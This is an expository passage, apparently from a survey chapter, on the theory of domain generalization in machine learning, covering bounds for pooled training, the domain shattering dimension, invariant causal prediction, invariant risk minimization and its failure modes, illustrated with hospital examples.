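*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the DomainBed suite and found that carefully implemented pooled training performs as well as the best specialised methods on the suite's seven datasets. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2022), a rewritten version of the paper by Li, Gouk and Hospedales, offers an explanation. It proves that for any learning method there is some population on which its excess error is also on the order of 1/√(kn) + 1/√k. Knowing that the relation between input and label never changes, as under covariate shift, doesn't improve this rate.

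The proof combines two kinds of difficult population, because a method that must handle every population has to handle both. One contains a single hospital, so the task is ordinary learning from kn patients. In the other, all the patients at any one hospital are identical, so a thousand records from one hospital hold no more information than a single record, and the learner in effect has only k examples.

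The bound concerns the worst population, so a method built for a narrower family could still do better. It also concerns the rate, not the constant. If complexity falls exactly like one over the square root of the sample size, the upper bound for pooled training is about ten times the lower bound for all methods, which leaves room for an improvement large enough to matter to a hospital. Li and colleagues therefore ask anyone who claims to beat pooled training to prove a faster rate or a better constant, or to show that their class of models extrapolates to new domains without more data.

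Gouk and colleagues also examine two stronger assumptions, each added to covariate shift. The first is that no two domains are more than σ apart, by a distance that takes every predictor's loss into account. The excess error of pooled training is then at most σ plus the usual sampling term for patients, however few domains there are. This bound can be useful when all hospitals treat the same groups of patients in different proportions. For example, a hospital with proportions of 20%, 30% and 50% is at most 0.1 from one with 30%, 30% and 40%. Under this assumption too, no other method can do much better than pooled training when there are few domains.

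Suppose instead that no kind of patient is more than ρ times as common at one hospital as at another. A classifier with an error of 1% at one hospital then has an error of at most ρ% at any other, because each kind of patient it gets wrong is at most ρ times as common there. The 1/√k term disappears, and one hospital with enough records is sufficient if the class contains a rule that makes no mistakes. But ρ is infinite if even one group of patients found at another hospital is absent from the source hospital.

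All these results concern average error, which can be low even when a model fails at particular hospitals. Li and colleagues convert an average error A into a bound that holds on a fraction 1 − κ of domains, namely A + √(A(1 − κ)/κ). If the average error is 1%, the error is at most about 45% on 95% of domains. Dividing A by κ gives a bound of 20%, and this simpler bound is at least as tight as their formula whenever it is below 100%. Both figures are too high to be reassuring, and average error is rarely as low as 1%.

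### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork and colleagues aim directly for low error on almost every domain. They assume that the class contains a *universal predictor*, which has fairly low error on every domain in the population but needn't be the best predictor on any of them. They assume nothing else about how the domains are related. They ask how many domains a learner must see, and call this number the *domain sample complexity*.

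The answer depends on how freely predictors can succeed on some domains and fail on others. Fix an error threshold τ and a margin α. The class *shatters* a set of domains if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, it contains a predictor h with

err(h, D) < τ − α for every D in one group, and err(h, D) > τ for every D in the other.

The *domain shattering dimension*, G, is the size of the largest set of domains that the class shatters. It is defined like VC dimension, but with domains in place of inputs and success or failure in place of labels.

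Let τ be 30% and α be 5%. To shatter hospitals A and B, the class must contain four classifiers: one with an error below 25% at both hospitals, one with an error above 30% at both, one with an error below 25% at A and above 30% at B, and one with the reverse. Knowing that a classifier's error is below 25% at A is then not enough to tell whether its error at B is below 25% or above 30%.

G depends on the class and the population together. If every classifier in a rich class has an error below 30% at every hospital, G is zero, and the learner needs no data. G is also zero if the classifiers differ only on patients whom no hospital sees. An older measure, the fat-shattering dimension, lets the threshold vary from one domain to the next. It can be large even when every classifier's error is below 30%, because the errors may still fall on different sides of another threshold, such as 10%.

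### How many domains are enough

The learner uses min-max training, since pooled training can prefer a predictor that fails on half the domains. It needs enough patients from each hospital to estimate every classifier's error to within ε, which takes on the order of (d + log(k/δ))/ε² patients, where d is the VC dimension. If the universal predictor's error is at most τ − α − 2ε everywhere, then with probability 1 − δ the min-max predictor's error exceeds τ on at most a fraction

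γ = O((G log²k + log(1/δ))/k)

of domains. With τ = 30%, α = 5% and ε = 1%, some classifier in the class must have an error of at most 23% at every hospital. The learner doesn't need to choose τ or α itself. The same predictor comes with a whole range of guarantees, in which a looser error threshold applies to more hospitals.

The fraction of failures shrinks like 1/k, up to logarithmic factors, which is faster than the 1/√k rate for average error. The rate is faster because a universal predictor passes everywhere, so one failure at a source rules out a candidate, as in the example with 1,000 candidates.

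The proof extends that example to infinite classes. First, Dwork and colleagues show that the min-max predictor's true error is below τ − α at every source, because its highest estimated source error is no higher than the universal predictor's and each estimate is off by less than ε.

Next, they turn each predictor into a list with one entry per hospital. The entry is "pass" if the predictor's error there is below τ − α, "fail" if it is above τ, and blank if it is in between. Learning theorists call a list with blanks a *partial concept*. By definition, the VC dimension of this collection of lists is G. They then have to show that a list with "pass" at every source is unlikely to have "fail" at more than a fraction γ of all hospitals.

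To do this, they imagine drawing 2k hospitals and picking half of them at random as the sources. A lemma by Noga Alon and colleagues shows that about (2k)^(G log 2k) complete lists on these hospitals are enough to match every partial list wherever it has an entry. If a complete list contains "fail" at more than a fraction γ/4 of the 2k hospitals, the probability that none of those failures is at a source is at most (1 − γ/4)^k. Multiplying this by the number of lists gives the theorem. This is the same calculation as the earlier one with 1,000 × 0.9^k, and the logarithm of the number of lists produces the term G log²k.

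Blanks do no harm because the min-max predictor has none at the sources, and a blank at a new hospital means an error of at most τ, which is all that is guaranteed. But the theorem does not specify its constant, so a health ministry cannot use it to calculate how many hospitals to recruit.

### How many domains are necessary

Dwork and colleagues also prove that γ can't shrink faster than (G + log(1/δ))/k, so their upper bound is close to the best possible. The argument resembles the one with reversed diagnoses. It uses G hospitals that the class shatters, each with a twin. The twin combines the hospital's own patients, with every diagnosis reversed, and other patients whom every classifier in the class diagnoses correctly. With τ = 30% and α = 5%, the reversed patients make up about 36% of the twin. Any classifier then has an error of at least 26.3% at the hospital or at its twin. But if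 only one of the two is chosen from each pair, some classifier in the class has an error below 25% at all those chosen, whichever they are.

Suppose the real population contains one member of each pair. A learner that hasn't seen a particular pair can only guess which member is real. These hospitals are also rare, with a combined probability of 4γ, so most random draws miss them. The proof shows that the learner needs at least G/(16γ) sources. For G = 10 and γ = 1%, that is 63.

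The lower bound has two limitations. It applies to a stricter error threshold than the upper bound (just under 26.3% in the example, versus 30%), and it may require adding the twins to the population. Some addition to the population is unavoidable. If every hospital treated entirely different kinds of patients, one classifier could be best at all of them, and a learner that knew the whole family of possible hospitals could return it without any data, even if G were large.

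Dwork and colleagues prove that G is at most on the order of d log(1/α), so any class that can be learned within one hospital can also be learned across hospitals, given a universal predictor and enough hospitals. They also construct classes that reach this limit, so G can exceed the VC dimension. Thresholds on one lab value, for example, have VC dimension 1. But at a hospital where ill and healthy patients alternate along the scale, raising the threshold moves its error above and below 30% repeatedly, in small steps. Other hospitals can have other patterns, so the threshold's position determines which hospitals it passes at and which it fails at. Finer patterns have smaller steps, so a margin of α limits such a set to about log(1/α) hospitals.

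For a large neural network, a bound based on VC dimension may require more hospitals than exist. G could be far smaller if real hospitals are alike, but Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that G is generally hard to compute.

### Covering the population

One way to bound G is to group similar domains. Suppose every hospital in the population is close to at least one of N reference hospitals. Two hospitals are close if any classifier with an error of at most τ at one has an error within α/2 of that at the other. Dwork and colleagues prove that G is then at most N. The class can't shatter two hospitals that are close to the same reference, because an error below τ − α at one implies an error below τ at the other. The learner doesn't need to know the reference hospitals or measure any distances.

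Deng, Ding and colleagues had used the same random-draw model with a different method in *Representation via Representations* (2020). They train an encoder together with a predictor and a discriminator, a network trained to identify which source each encoded record came from. The encoder is trained to make the predictor accurate and the discriminator inaccurate. For a population with finitely many distinct domains, they prove that the discriminator's best score approaches a fixed limit as the number of sources grows. That limit measures how distinguishable all the domains in the population are after encoding, so with enough sources the training objective reflects the whole population.

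However, their guarantee applies to an unseen domain only if that domain is close to one of the sources, so the sources must cover the population. If there are 20 equally common types of hospital, 117 random draws are enough to include every type with 95% confidence. If one type is missing, a guarantee can still hold for 95% of hospitals, but it won't cover hospitals of the missing type.

### Too few domains

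Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (2024), argue that the disappointing results on benchmarks come from the small number of domains. DomainBed's datasets have between three and six domains each. Their theorem gives the learner unlimited data from each of k domains, with m possible inputs, and shows that on some population its average error exceeds the lowest possible by at least a constant times the smaller of

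(m − 1)/(kh) and √((m − 1)/k).

In the difficult populations used to prove this bound, the correct label can differ between domains, so each domain provides only one observation of which label is more common. The number h, between 0 and 1, measures how uneven the split between labels is. Halving the excess error takes four times as many domains when the split is almost even, but only twice as many when nearly all domains have the same label. The latter matches the faster rate possible with a universal predictor.

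Wang and colleagues varied the number of training domains in Colored MNIST. For each training domain, they drew the strength of the link between colour and label at random from the range 0 to 1, and they tested on a domain where colour was uninformative. As before, shape alone allows at most 75% accuracy.

| Training domains | Pooled training | Group DRO (min-max) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 67.1% |
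| 10 | 72.3% | 72.2% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 74.4% |

The gains are clear, and the two methods perform almost equally well throughout, as expected from the results on pooled training. But adding domains also added images, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of the two.

It also doesn't explain the failure on the original Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the label well in both training domains but is misleading in the test domain. Even with a thousand more training domains between those two, colour would still predict the training labels better than shape. The original test domain isn't drawn from the same population as the training domains, and the new experiment succeeds because its test domain lies in the middle of the range.

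### A bound that uses curvature

In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) object that these theories treat domains as points without geometry, and they add a limit on how far any domain may differ from the average one. Let ν be the mixture of all domains in the population, and let r(x) be how many times more common an input x is in a given domain than in ν. The population is *C-regular* if the average of r² over ν is at most C for every domain. This average is 1 for a domain identical to ν, and 10 for a hospital that treats only one kind of patient if that kind makes up 10% of patients overall.

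They also assume covariate shift, and that the space of encoded inputs has positive curvature of at least K, in a technical sense that generalises the curvature of a sphere. The gap between the average error on new domains and the training error is then at most the sum of two complexity terms, a sampling term for patients, and a new term for domains on the order of

√((C − 1) log(1/δ)/(kK)).

The new term comes from how much the result could change if the learner had drawn a different hospital in place of one of its sources, which depends on the distance between the two hospitals' distributions. In a positively curved space, a distribution whose average r² is small can't lie far from ν. This limit tightens as curvature increases, much as points on a smaller, more curved sphere can't be as far apart.

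Errors lie between 0 and 1, so replacing one of k hospitals changes the average by at most 1/k. The paper's formula bounds the change by √(8(C − 1)/K)/k, which is smaller than 1/k only if the curvature K exceeds 8(C − 1), or 72 when C = 10. Below that level, the standard argument gives a better term without using any geometry.

To test the role of curvature, the paper maps images onto several spheres of equal radius and varies that radius; a smaller radius means more curvature. On three image datasets, the gap between the error on the held-out domain and the training error was mostly smaller on smaller spheres. The main exception was the photographs in PACS, a dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where the gap stayed small at every radius. Smaller spheres also make the training data harder to fit, and higher training error can narrow the gap without any improvement on the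 held-out domain. Wang and colleagues found that training accuracy varied with the radius, and they describe the result only as supporting evidence. In a second experiment, training on more source domains mostly reduced the gap.

### Testing the random-draw assumption

The existence of a universal predictor is an unusually easy condition to check, because source errors are easy to measure and can refute it. If every classifier in the class has an error above 30% at some source, none of them can stay below 30% everywhere. If one classifier stays below 30% at a large number of randomly drawn sources, the theorem implies that it does so for most hospitals.

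The random-draw assumption does not hold for hospitals that share records, which are not chosen at random and tend to be large, well funded and interested in research. A ministry could make the assumption true by choosing source hospitals at random from a national register, but it would hold only for hospitals on that register, and only until their patients or equipment change.

Unlabelled records from the target give only a weak test of whether it comes from the same population as the sources. If the target and k sources are all random draws from that population, the target has the largest share of patients over 80 with probability 1/(k + 1). With 99 sources, this happens 1% of the time and would be a reason for suspicion, but with three it happens 25% of the time, so even an extreme target looks unremarkable. The test also can't detect a target whose patients are ordinary but whose measurements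 mean something different.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee puts no limit on the error at the exceptional hospitals. Suppose 5% of hospitals are rural. A classifier that is wrong about every patient at them can satisfy a guarantee with γ = 5%. If the developers draw three source hospitals at random, there is an 86% chance that none is rural, in which case the source data contain no sign of the problem.

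## Predictors that stay invariant across the sources

A guarantee for most hospitals is of little use to a hospital unlike the others, so another line of research looks for predictive relations that stay the same in every domain. Suppose the label is a patient's temperature. A high viral load may raise it at every hospital, while its link to the patient's ward depends on local practices. The ward is then a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in the sources through a relation that can change in the target. An *invariant predictor* uses only features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. If practices differ among the source hospitals, it may be possible to tell from their records which features are spurious.

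Invariance gives a simple bound on error in a new domain. Suppose that at every hospital, 90% of patients who test positive and 20% of those who test negative are ill. The rule "ill if the test is positive" is then wrong for 10% of the positives and 20% of the negatives, so its error at any hospital lies between 10% and 20%, however many patients test positive there. The bound requires both percentages to hold at the new hospital, but it doesn't require a measure of distance between hospitals or an assumption that they were sampled from a common population.

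### Testing every set of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure called *invariant causal prediction*. In its basic linear form it has three steps:

1. Take every possible set of features in turn, including the empty set.
2. Fit a linear regression of the outcome on that set, and test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same at every source. If they are not, reject the set.
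3. Return the features that belong to every surviving set.

Suppose the outcome is a patient's temperature and the features are viral load and heart rate, all measured as deviations from average in suitable units. Temperature equals viral load plus noise with variance 1, and heart rate equals temperature plus separate noise with variance 1. So viral load causes fever, and fever speeds up the heart. The two source hospitals differ only in the variance of viral load, which is 1 at hospital A and 4 at hospital B. With unlimited data, the regressions come out like this:

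| Features | Prediction at A | Prediction at B | Error variance at A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2 and 5 | Rejected |
| Viral load | 1 × load | 1 × load | 1 and 1 | Survives |
| Heart rate | 0.67 × rate | 0.83 × rate | 0.67 and 0.83 | Rejected |
| Both | 0.5 × load + 0.5 × rate | 0.5 × load + 0.5 × rate | 0.5 and 0.5 | Survives |

Viral load is the only feature in both surviving sets, so the procedure returns viral load, which is the true cause.

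If the direct causes of the outcome have the same relation to it at every source, and each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant set at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% the procedure returns only direct causes. This is because it returns the features shared by all the sets that pass, so if the set of true causes passes, every returned feature belongs to it. Ten features require 1,024 tests, but the proof relies only on the test of the true causes, so there is no need to correct for the number of tests.

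The drawback is that the procedure may return no features. If hospitals A and B were identical, for example, even the empty set would count as invariant, so the procedure would return nothing. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the procedure finds all the direct causes, given enough data, if for each feature there is a source in which only that feature was disturbed. Two sources can also be enough if one differs from the other by random changes to the noise in all the features at once.

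Peters and colleagues tested the procedure on yeast, with measurements of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The procedure identified eight cause-and-effect pairs that could be checked against held-out strains, and six were right. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time, and the rival methods got one or two of their top eight right. The results were less decisive for data from American schools. Peters and colleagues split 4,739 pupils by distance to the nearest four-year college and looked for causes of earning a degree among 13 attributes. The procedure failed to reject 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets of attributes. Only two attributes had a clear effect: the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree.

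The next step is to fit a predictor that uses the listed causes. If the list is complete, the prediction error is pure noise. The mean squared error at a new hospital then equals that at the sources for any distribution of viral loads, provided the causal relation holds there. But the list may omit some causes, and then the relation between the outcome and the listed causes can change from one hospital to the next.

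The procedure is fairly safe when its assumptions fail. A hidden cause or a nonlinear relation can make it reject every set of predictors, in which case it returns none rather than wrong ones. If it accepts a wrong set instead, Peters and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, the predictors it returns will probably still all be direct or indirect causes.

### Invariant risk minimization

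Testing every set of features doesn't work for images, which have thousands of pixels, none of which causes anything by itself. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed learning the features instead. In their example, a network learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand on green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network learns to recognise the landscape and fails on cows at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one collection stand on grass and 90% in another, the difference shows that the link between cows and grass is not stable.

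*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) learns a representation Φ, which turns each input into features, and a classifier w that acts on those features. It minimizes the total loss over the sources, subject to the constraint that no other classifier on Φ has lower loss than w on any single source. If a feature's relation to the label differs between two sources, the best classifier for that feature usually differs too, so the constraint rules the feature out.

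This problem is very hard to solve because checking the constraint means training a new classifier for every source. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty. It multiplies the model's output by a number w and asks whether changing w slightly from 1 would reduce the loss at a source. With Re for the loss at source e, it minimizes

Σe [ Re(Φ) + λ × (slope of Re(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ].

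If the slope is zero at every source, making the output slightly larger or smaller would not improve the fit at any of them. The number λ sets the weight given to invariance relative to accuracy.

When several predictors are invariant, IRM picks the most accurate one, whereas invariant causal prediction keeps only the variables they share. In the fever example, IRM would use both viral load and heart rate, because this gives an error variance of 0.5 at both sources, against 1 for viral load alone. Suppose patients at a third hospital take drugs that stop heart rate from following temperature. If heart rate there is unrelated noise with variance 1 and viral load varies as at hospital B, the error variance of the IRM predictor rises to 2.25, while viral load alone would still give 1. This increase could not be predicted from the records of A and B.

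However, IRM can still work under some changes that make invariant causal prediction fail. If temperature is noisier at one hospital than at another, the errors in predicting it from viral load, its true cause, have a different spread at each hospital, so the procedure of Peters and colleagues rejects viral load. The best prediction from viral load is still the same at both hospitals, so IRM can keep it.

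### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, the set of red and green digits described earlier, to test IRM. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training domains, but its correlation with the label reverses in the test domain.

| Method | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
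| Pooled training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Using IRM lowers training accuracy by almost 17 points and raises accuracy in the test domain by about 50. The resulting test accuracy is within about six points of that of a network trained without colour. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the IRM network's invariance was still imperfect, mainly for the few images with very high or very low scores.

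The experiment is a favourable case. It has only one spurious feature, the strength of that feature differs clearly between the two training domains, and the relation between shape and label is the same in all three domains by construction.

### How many sources are enough

With more spurious features, two sources are not enough. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models in which the label depends on hidden stable variables and the inputs mix these with unstable ones. If the inputs have d dimensions and the representation keeps r of them, invariance across roughly d − r + d/r sufficiently different sources implies invariance in every domain of the model. For a representation that keeps 10 of 100 dimensions, the guarantee requires about 100 hospitals. They call the result pessimistic because two domains often sufficed in their experiments, and they could not prove a similar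 result for nonlinear models.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found a sharper threshold for the number of sources. In their model, each patient has genuine features, whose distribution among the ill and among the healthy is the same at every hospital, and spurious features, whose averages among the ill and the healthy depend on the hospital. All features have Gaussian noise. The learner sees some mixture of the features and has unlimited data from each source. If the mixture is linear and there are more sources than spurious features, the best solution to the IRM problem uses only the genuine features. With fewer sources, it relies on spurious ones.

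For example, suppose two spurious markers each have noise of variance 1. Among ill patients, the markers average 2 and 1 at hospital A, and 1 and 2 at hospital B. Among healthy patients, the averages have the opposite sign. Neither marker is invariant by itself, but their sum averages 3 among the ill and −3 among the healthy at both hospitals. The rule "ill if the sum is positive" has an error of 1.7% at both sources, and IRM does not rule it out. At a hospital where both markers average −1 among the ill, the same rule is wrong for 92% of patients.

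A third hospital where both markers average 1 among the ill would show that the sum is not invariant, because it averages 2 there. No other combination of the two markers would look invariant across all three hospitals either. In general, each source adds one equation that the weights on the spurious features must satisfy. If there are at least as many weights as equations, the learner can usually solve the equations and build a spurious feature that looks invariant. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, with too few sources, a predictor that uses only spurious features can have a lower source error than the best invariant predictor.

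The result is worse when the mixture is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the best invariant predictor on the training data and nearly minimizes the penalized IRM objective. On a domain whose spurious features lie far enough from those of the sources, it gives the same predictions as a model trained on the pooled sources for nearly every input. If the spurious correlations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. High-dimensional Gaussian data concentrate in thin regions, so a predictor can closely match the invariant one in those regions and follow a different rule everywhere else with little effect on the training objective. The same results hold for several alternatives to IRM, including risk extrapolation. A guarantee for nonlinear models therefore needs either sources that roughly cover the possible domains or a limit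 on what the model can do between them.

### A flaw in the practical penalty

IRMv1's practical penalty can also accept predictors that are not invariant, even with a single spurious feature. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) studies such cases.

Suppose half the patients at every hospital are ill, and a test gives the right diagnosis for 90% of patients. The admission note also suggests a diagnosis, which is right for 80% of patients at hospital A and 75% at hospital B. Among both the ill and the healthy, the test and the note make mistakes independently. The model gives each patient a score, the target is 1 for the ill and −1 for the healthy, and the loss is the squared difference between score and target. The best invariant predictor gives 0.8 after a positive test and −0.8 after a negative one. Its average loss is 0.36 at every hospital.

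Another predictor gives a score with the same sign as the test result. The score's size is 0.956 when the note agrees with the test and 0.294 when it doesn't. Multiplying these scores by any number other than 1 raises the loss at both hospitals, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero. The loss is 0.302 at hospital A and 0.335 at hospital B, both lower than the invariant predictor's 0.36, so this predictor does better on the IRMv1 objective than the invariant one. At a hospital where the note is right for only 10% of patients, its loss is 0.765. Pooled training on equal numbers of patients from A and B gives a loss of 0.607 there, so in this case IRMv1 does worse than ignoring invariance. All three predictors give the same yes-or-no diagnoses, so only the risk scores are worse.

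The full IRM constraint would detect the error. Among patients with a positive test and a negative note, 69% are ill at hospital A and 75% at hospital B, so no single score can be best at both. IRMv1 misses this difference because it checks only whether one overall multiplier for the scores is right on average.

Solving the equations for this example under squared loss shows that the extra solutions exist only if the test is wrong for less than about 14.6% of patients. In Colored MNIST, the shape gives the wrong label 25% of the time, so the original design could not have revealed this flaw. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* varied the experiment and found that the failure was more visible when colour was the invariant feature and shape was the spurious one.

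### Needing fewer sources

Other methods need fewer sources because they assume more about the genuine features. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, the genuine features of ill patients have the same distribution everywhere, so the average record of an ill patient can differ between hospitals only because of spurious features. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022), by Haoxiang Wang, Haozhe Si and colleagues, uses these differences to find the spurious directions in the data and remove them. A method that uses only averages needs d + 1 sources when there are d spurious features, the same number as IRM.

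The second method compares how much the records of patients with the same diagnosis vary at different hospitals. If the noise in the spurious features has a different variance at two hospitals, subtracting one covariance matrix from the other leaves only the spurious directions, and it leaves all of them. Two hospitals can therefore be enough, however many spurious features there are. Both methods need only standard matrix calculations, so they avoid IRM's difficult optimization problem.

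In 2021, Yining Chen, Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues had already reduced the number of sources needed with *iterative feature matching*. In each round, their algorithm looks for features whose distribution within each label matches across sources, and removes more spurious directions. Under a variant of the same model, they prove that the number of sources it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features, whereas the number needed by pooled training and IRM grows linearly.

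The extra assumption about the features can easily fail. In the fever example, viral load varies more at hospital B than at hospital A, though its effect on temperature is the same. A method that treats any feature whose spread differs between sources as spurious would discard viral load, the true cause. Invariant causal prediction and IRM would keep it, because they require only that the label's relation to the features stay the same. A network of three hospitals can't meet IRM's condition on the number of sources, but it may not meet the extra assumption either.

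### Overlap and lost information

Even if a relation is perfectly invariant, the learner may not know it where the sources have no data. Vuong and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues that generalization is impossible, even in a simple linear setting, unless the causal features at the target lie within the range that the sources cover. Comparing source data with unlabelled target data can often reveal a lack of overlap in measured features, but not in hidden causes that the learner has to infer.

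Ahuja and colleagues also added an *information bottleneck* to IRM, which favors the representation that keeps the least information about the input. Suppose viral load alone determines whether a patient is ill. A classifier that also gives a tiny weight to heart rate may make no mistakes on the sources, because no source patient has a heart rate extreme enough to change the answer. It then fails on patients at a new hospital whose heart rates are that extreme. The bottleneck removes heart rate because the classifier doesn't need it to classify the source patients correctly.

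Vuong and colleagues show that the bottleneck can discard a feature needed in the target. Suppose shape and colour both predict the label perfectly in the sources, but only shape does in the target. Colour is simpler, so the bottleneck may discard shape without losing source accuracy. When they trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 44.1% as they raised the weight of the bottleneck from 1 to 100.

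This is part of their analysis of necessary and sufficient conditions. If the sources together cover all values of the causal features, a predictor that is optimal on every source is also optimal on every domain, given any one of three additions:

- The representation contains only invariant information.
- The sources cover all combinations of causal and spurious features.
- The predictor stays optimal under every transformation of the inputs that leaves the invariant information intact.

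A few sources aren't enough to verify any of these. Vuong and colleagues also prove that a representation can support a classifier that is optimal on every domain if and only if it keeps all the invariant information in the input. The representation may keep other information too. Many methods that aim at one of the three additions lose some invariant information or some source accuracy. For example, this happens when a method forces the features of two hospitals to look alike even though the disease is more common at one of them.

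The paper's method avoids that conflict by aligning features only among inputs that get the same prediction. On five image datasets it averages 64.6% accuracy, against 63.3% for pooled training, though other methods beat it on two of the five. The paper also recommends combining several models, since different models may keep different parts of the invariant information. These steps make success more likely, but the condition still can't be verified.

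### When features are only nearly invariant

Real features are rarely exactly invariant, so a useful theorem has to bound how much a feature's small variation across the sources can grow in the target. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes this growth with an *expansion function*.

They define the *variation* of a feature over a set of domains as the largest distance between its distributions in any two of them, among examples with the same label. Its *informativeness* measures how well the feature separates the labels, taking the worst domain for each pair of labels. An expansion function s is increasing, is never smaller than its input, and goes to zero as its input does. Domain generalization is *learnable* in their sense if some s satisfies

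variation over all domains ≤ s(variation over the sources)

for every feature that is informative enough on the sources. The restriction to informative features matters because a feature that captures only noise may look stable in the sources by accident.

Suppose half the patients at every hospital are ill, and the feature is the classifier's yes-or-no answer. If this feature varies by at most 2 percentage points among the sources and s(x) = 3x, it varies by at most 6 points across all hospitals. A classifier whose highest error on the sources is 12% then has an error of at most 18% at any hospital.

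For classifiers that combine several features, the variation has to cover every weighted sum of them. Two markers might each be positive in half of the ill patients at both hospitals, but always agree at one hospital and always disagree at the other. Each marker alone shows no variation, but their sum does. If the last layer of the classifier is linear, Ye and colleagues prove that the gap between the highest error over all domains and the highest source error is at most a constant times s(V), where V is this stricter variation. For other classifiers the bound is on the order of

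s(V)^(α²/(α + d)²),

where d is the number of features and α describes how fast their distributions tail off. If α equals d, the exponent is 1/4, and a value of 6% for s(V) becomes 49% even before multiplying by the constant. The general bound is therefore informative only for very small variation or very well-behaved features.

Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For a broad range of expansion functions, they construct problems in which the classifier with the lowest source error has a gap of at least a constant times s(V). So the expansion function measures the difficulty of the problem, and better analysis can't remove it from the bound.

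The theorem suggests how to choose among trained models. Accuracy on held-out source data tends to favour models that fit the sources too closely, so Ye and colleagues choose a model with high accuracy and low variation. In their experiments, this picked models with higher accuracy on unseen domains than the usual criteria did. The rule needs only source data, but the guarantee also needs the expansion function s, which describes unobserved domains. For example, every source image with label 0 might have a red background and every one with label 1 a blue background, with the colours reversed in the target. Colour then has no variation among the sources but the largest possible variation overall, so no expansion function fits the problem.

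### What source data can refute

Source data can show that a feature is not invariant, given enough patients. In the example with the admission note, the share of ill patients among those with a positive test and a negative note is 69% at one hospital and 75% at the other. A standard test at the 5% level needs about 950 such patients from each hospital to detect this difference with 80% probability. With 100 from each, the test will usually miss the difference, and the learner may keep a spurious feature. Comparing two similar groups can also rule out little, as in the school data, where 1,565 sets survived.

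More patients solve this problem, but they can't show that a relation will hold at the target. Heart rate and viral load together passed every test at hospitals A and B, even with unlimited data. The combination was invariant there because neither hospital had changed how heart rate responds to fever. A test of invariance covers only the changes that occurred among the sources, so it helps to choose sources that differ in as many relevant ways as possible.

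If the hospitals are random draws from a population, the earlier calculation for 1,000 candidate classifiers also works for a single relation chosen in advance. If the relation holds at all three source hospitals, then with 95% confidence it fails at no more than 63% of hospitals in the population. Lowering that bound to 5% requires the relation to hold at 59 source hospitals. A claim about every hospital requires other information, usually knowledge of which causal mechanisms can change.

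### When the best rule changes with the domain

If even the causal features have different effects at different hospitals, no single invariant predictor is best everywhere. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this case in *Chaos Is a LADDER*. Their method, LADDER, separates each input into causal content, which the classifier uses, and style, which describes the content's surroundings. In a wildlife camera photograph, the content might be an animal and the style a cloudy forest. LADDER trains a separate classifier on the content from each source. To make predictions for a target, it finds the sources whose style distributions are closest to the target's and averages their classifiers' outputs, giving closer sources more weight.

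This approach needs unlabelled inputs from the target, which makes the problem easier than having no target data. The model doesn't change, and style affects only the weights, so the classifier can't use the forest to identify the animal.

The guarantee replaces invariance with smoothness: the difference between the best rules for two domains is at most a constant times the distance between their style distributions. It also assumes that the sources and the target are random draws from one population, and that each domain's rule has a simple parametric form. The error in the estimated rule then comes from fitting the source classifiers, from estimating the style distributions, and from the distance to the nearest sources. The last part is on the order of

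(K/E)^(1/m),

where E is the number of sources, K is the number of nearby ones that LADDER uses, and m is the dimension of the space of possible style distributions. With 64 sources and K = 1, this is 0.125 if m is 2 and 0.5 if m is 6. A network of a few hospitals can't make it small unless hospitals differ in only one or two ways.

Jiang and colleagues tested LADDER on photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations. It classified 61.7% correctly, compared with 42.3% for pooled training and 44.4% for an equal average of the same source classifiers, so the weights mattered. It was weaker on rare species, scoring 11.6% on a measure that counts all species equally, while a rival method that also uses unlabelled target data scored 14.7%. The weights made little difference on satellite images from new years, where LADDER scored 50.2%, the equal average 49.7% and pooled training 46.7%.

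Two sources with similar styles but very different rules would refute the smoothness assumption for a given constant. On the satellite images, Jiang and colleagues found that classifiers did transfer less well between domains whose styles were further apart. But a new hospital's style can match a source's exactly while its rule differs. The new batch of laboratory chemicals in the earlier example could cause this, and LADDER would then give the most weight to the wrong classifier.

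## Assumptions about which causal mechanisms change

Experts often have some idea which relations will hold in a new domain. A doctor, for example, knows that prescribing habits differ between hospitals, while a drug's effect on the heart probably doesn't. Invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimization try to infer the stable relations from differences among the source domains. Other methods start from an explicit assumption about which mechanisms can change and derive what it implies for the target domain.

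### Selection diagrams

In a *causal diagram*, each variable is a point, with arrows pointing to it from its direct causes. A *mechanism* determines the variable's value from those causes and unmeasured influences. A dashed double-headed arrow connects two variables that share an unmeasured cause.

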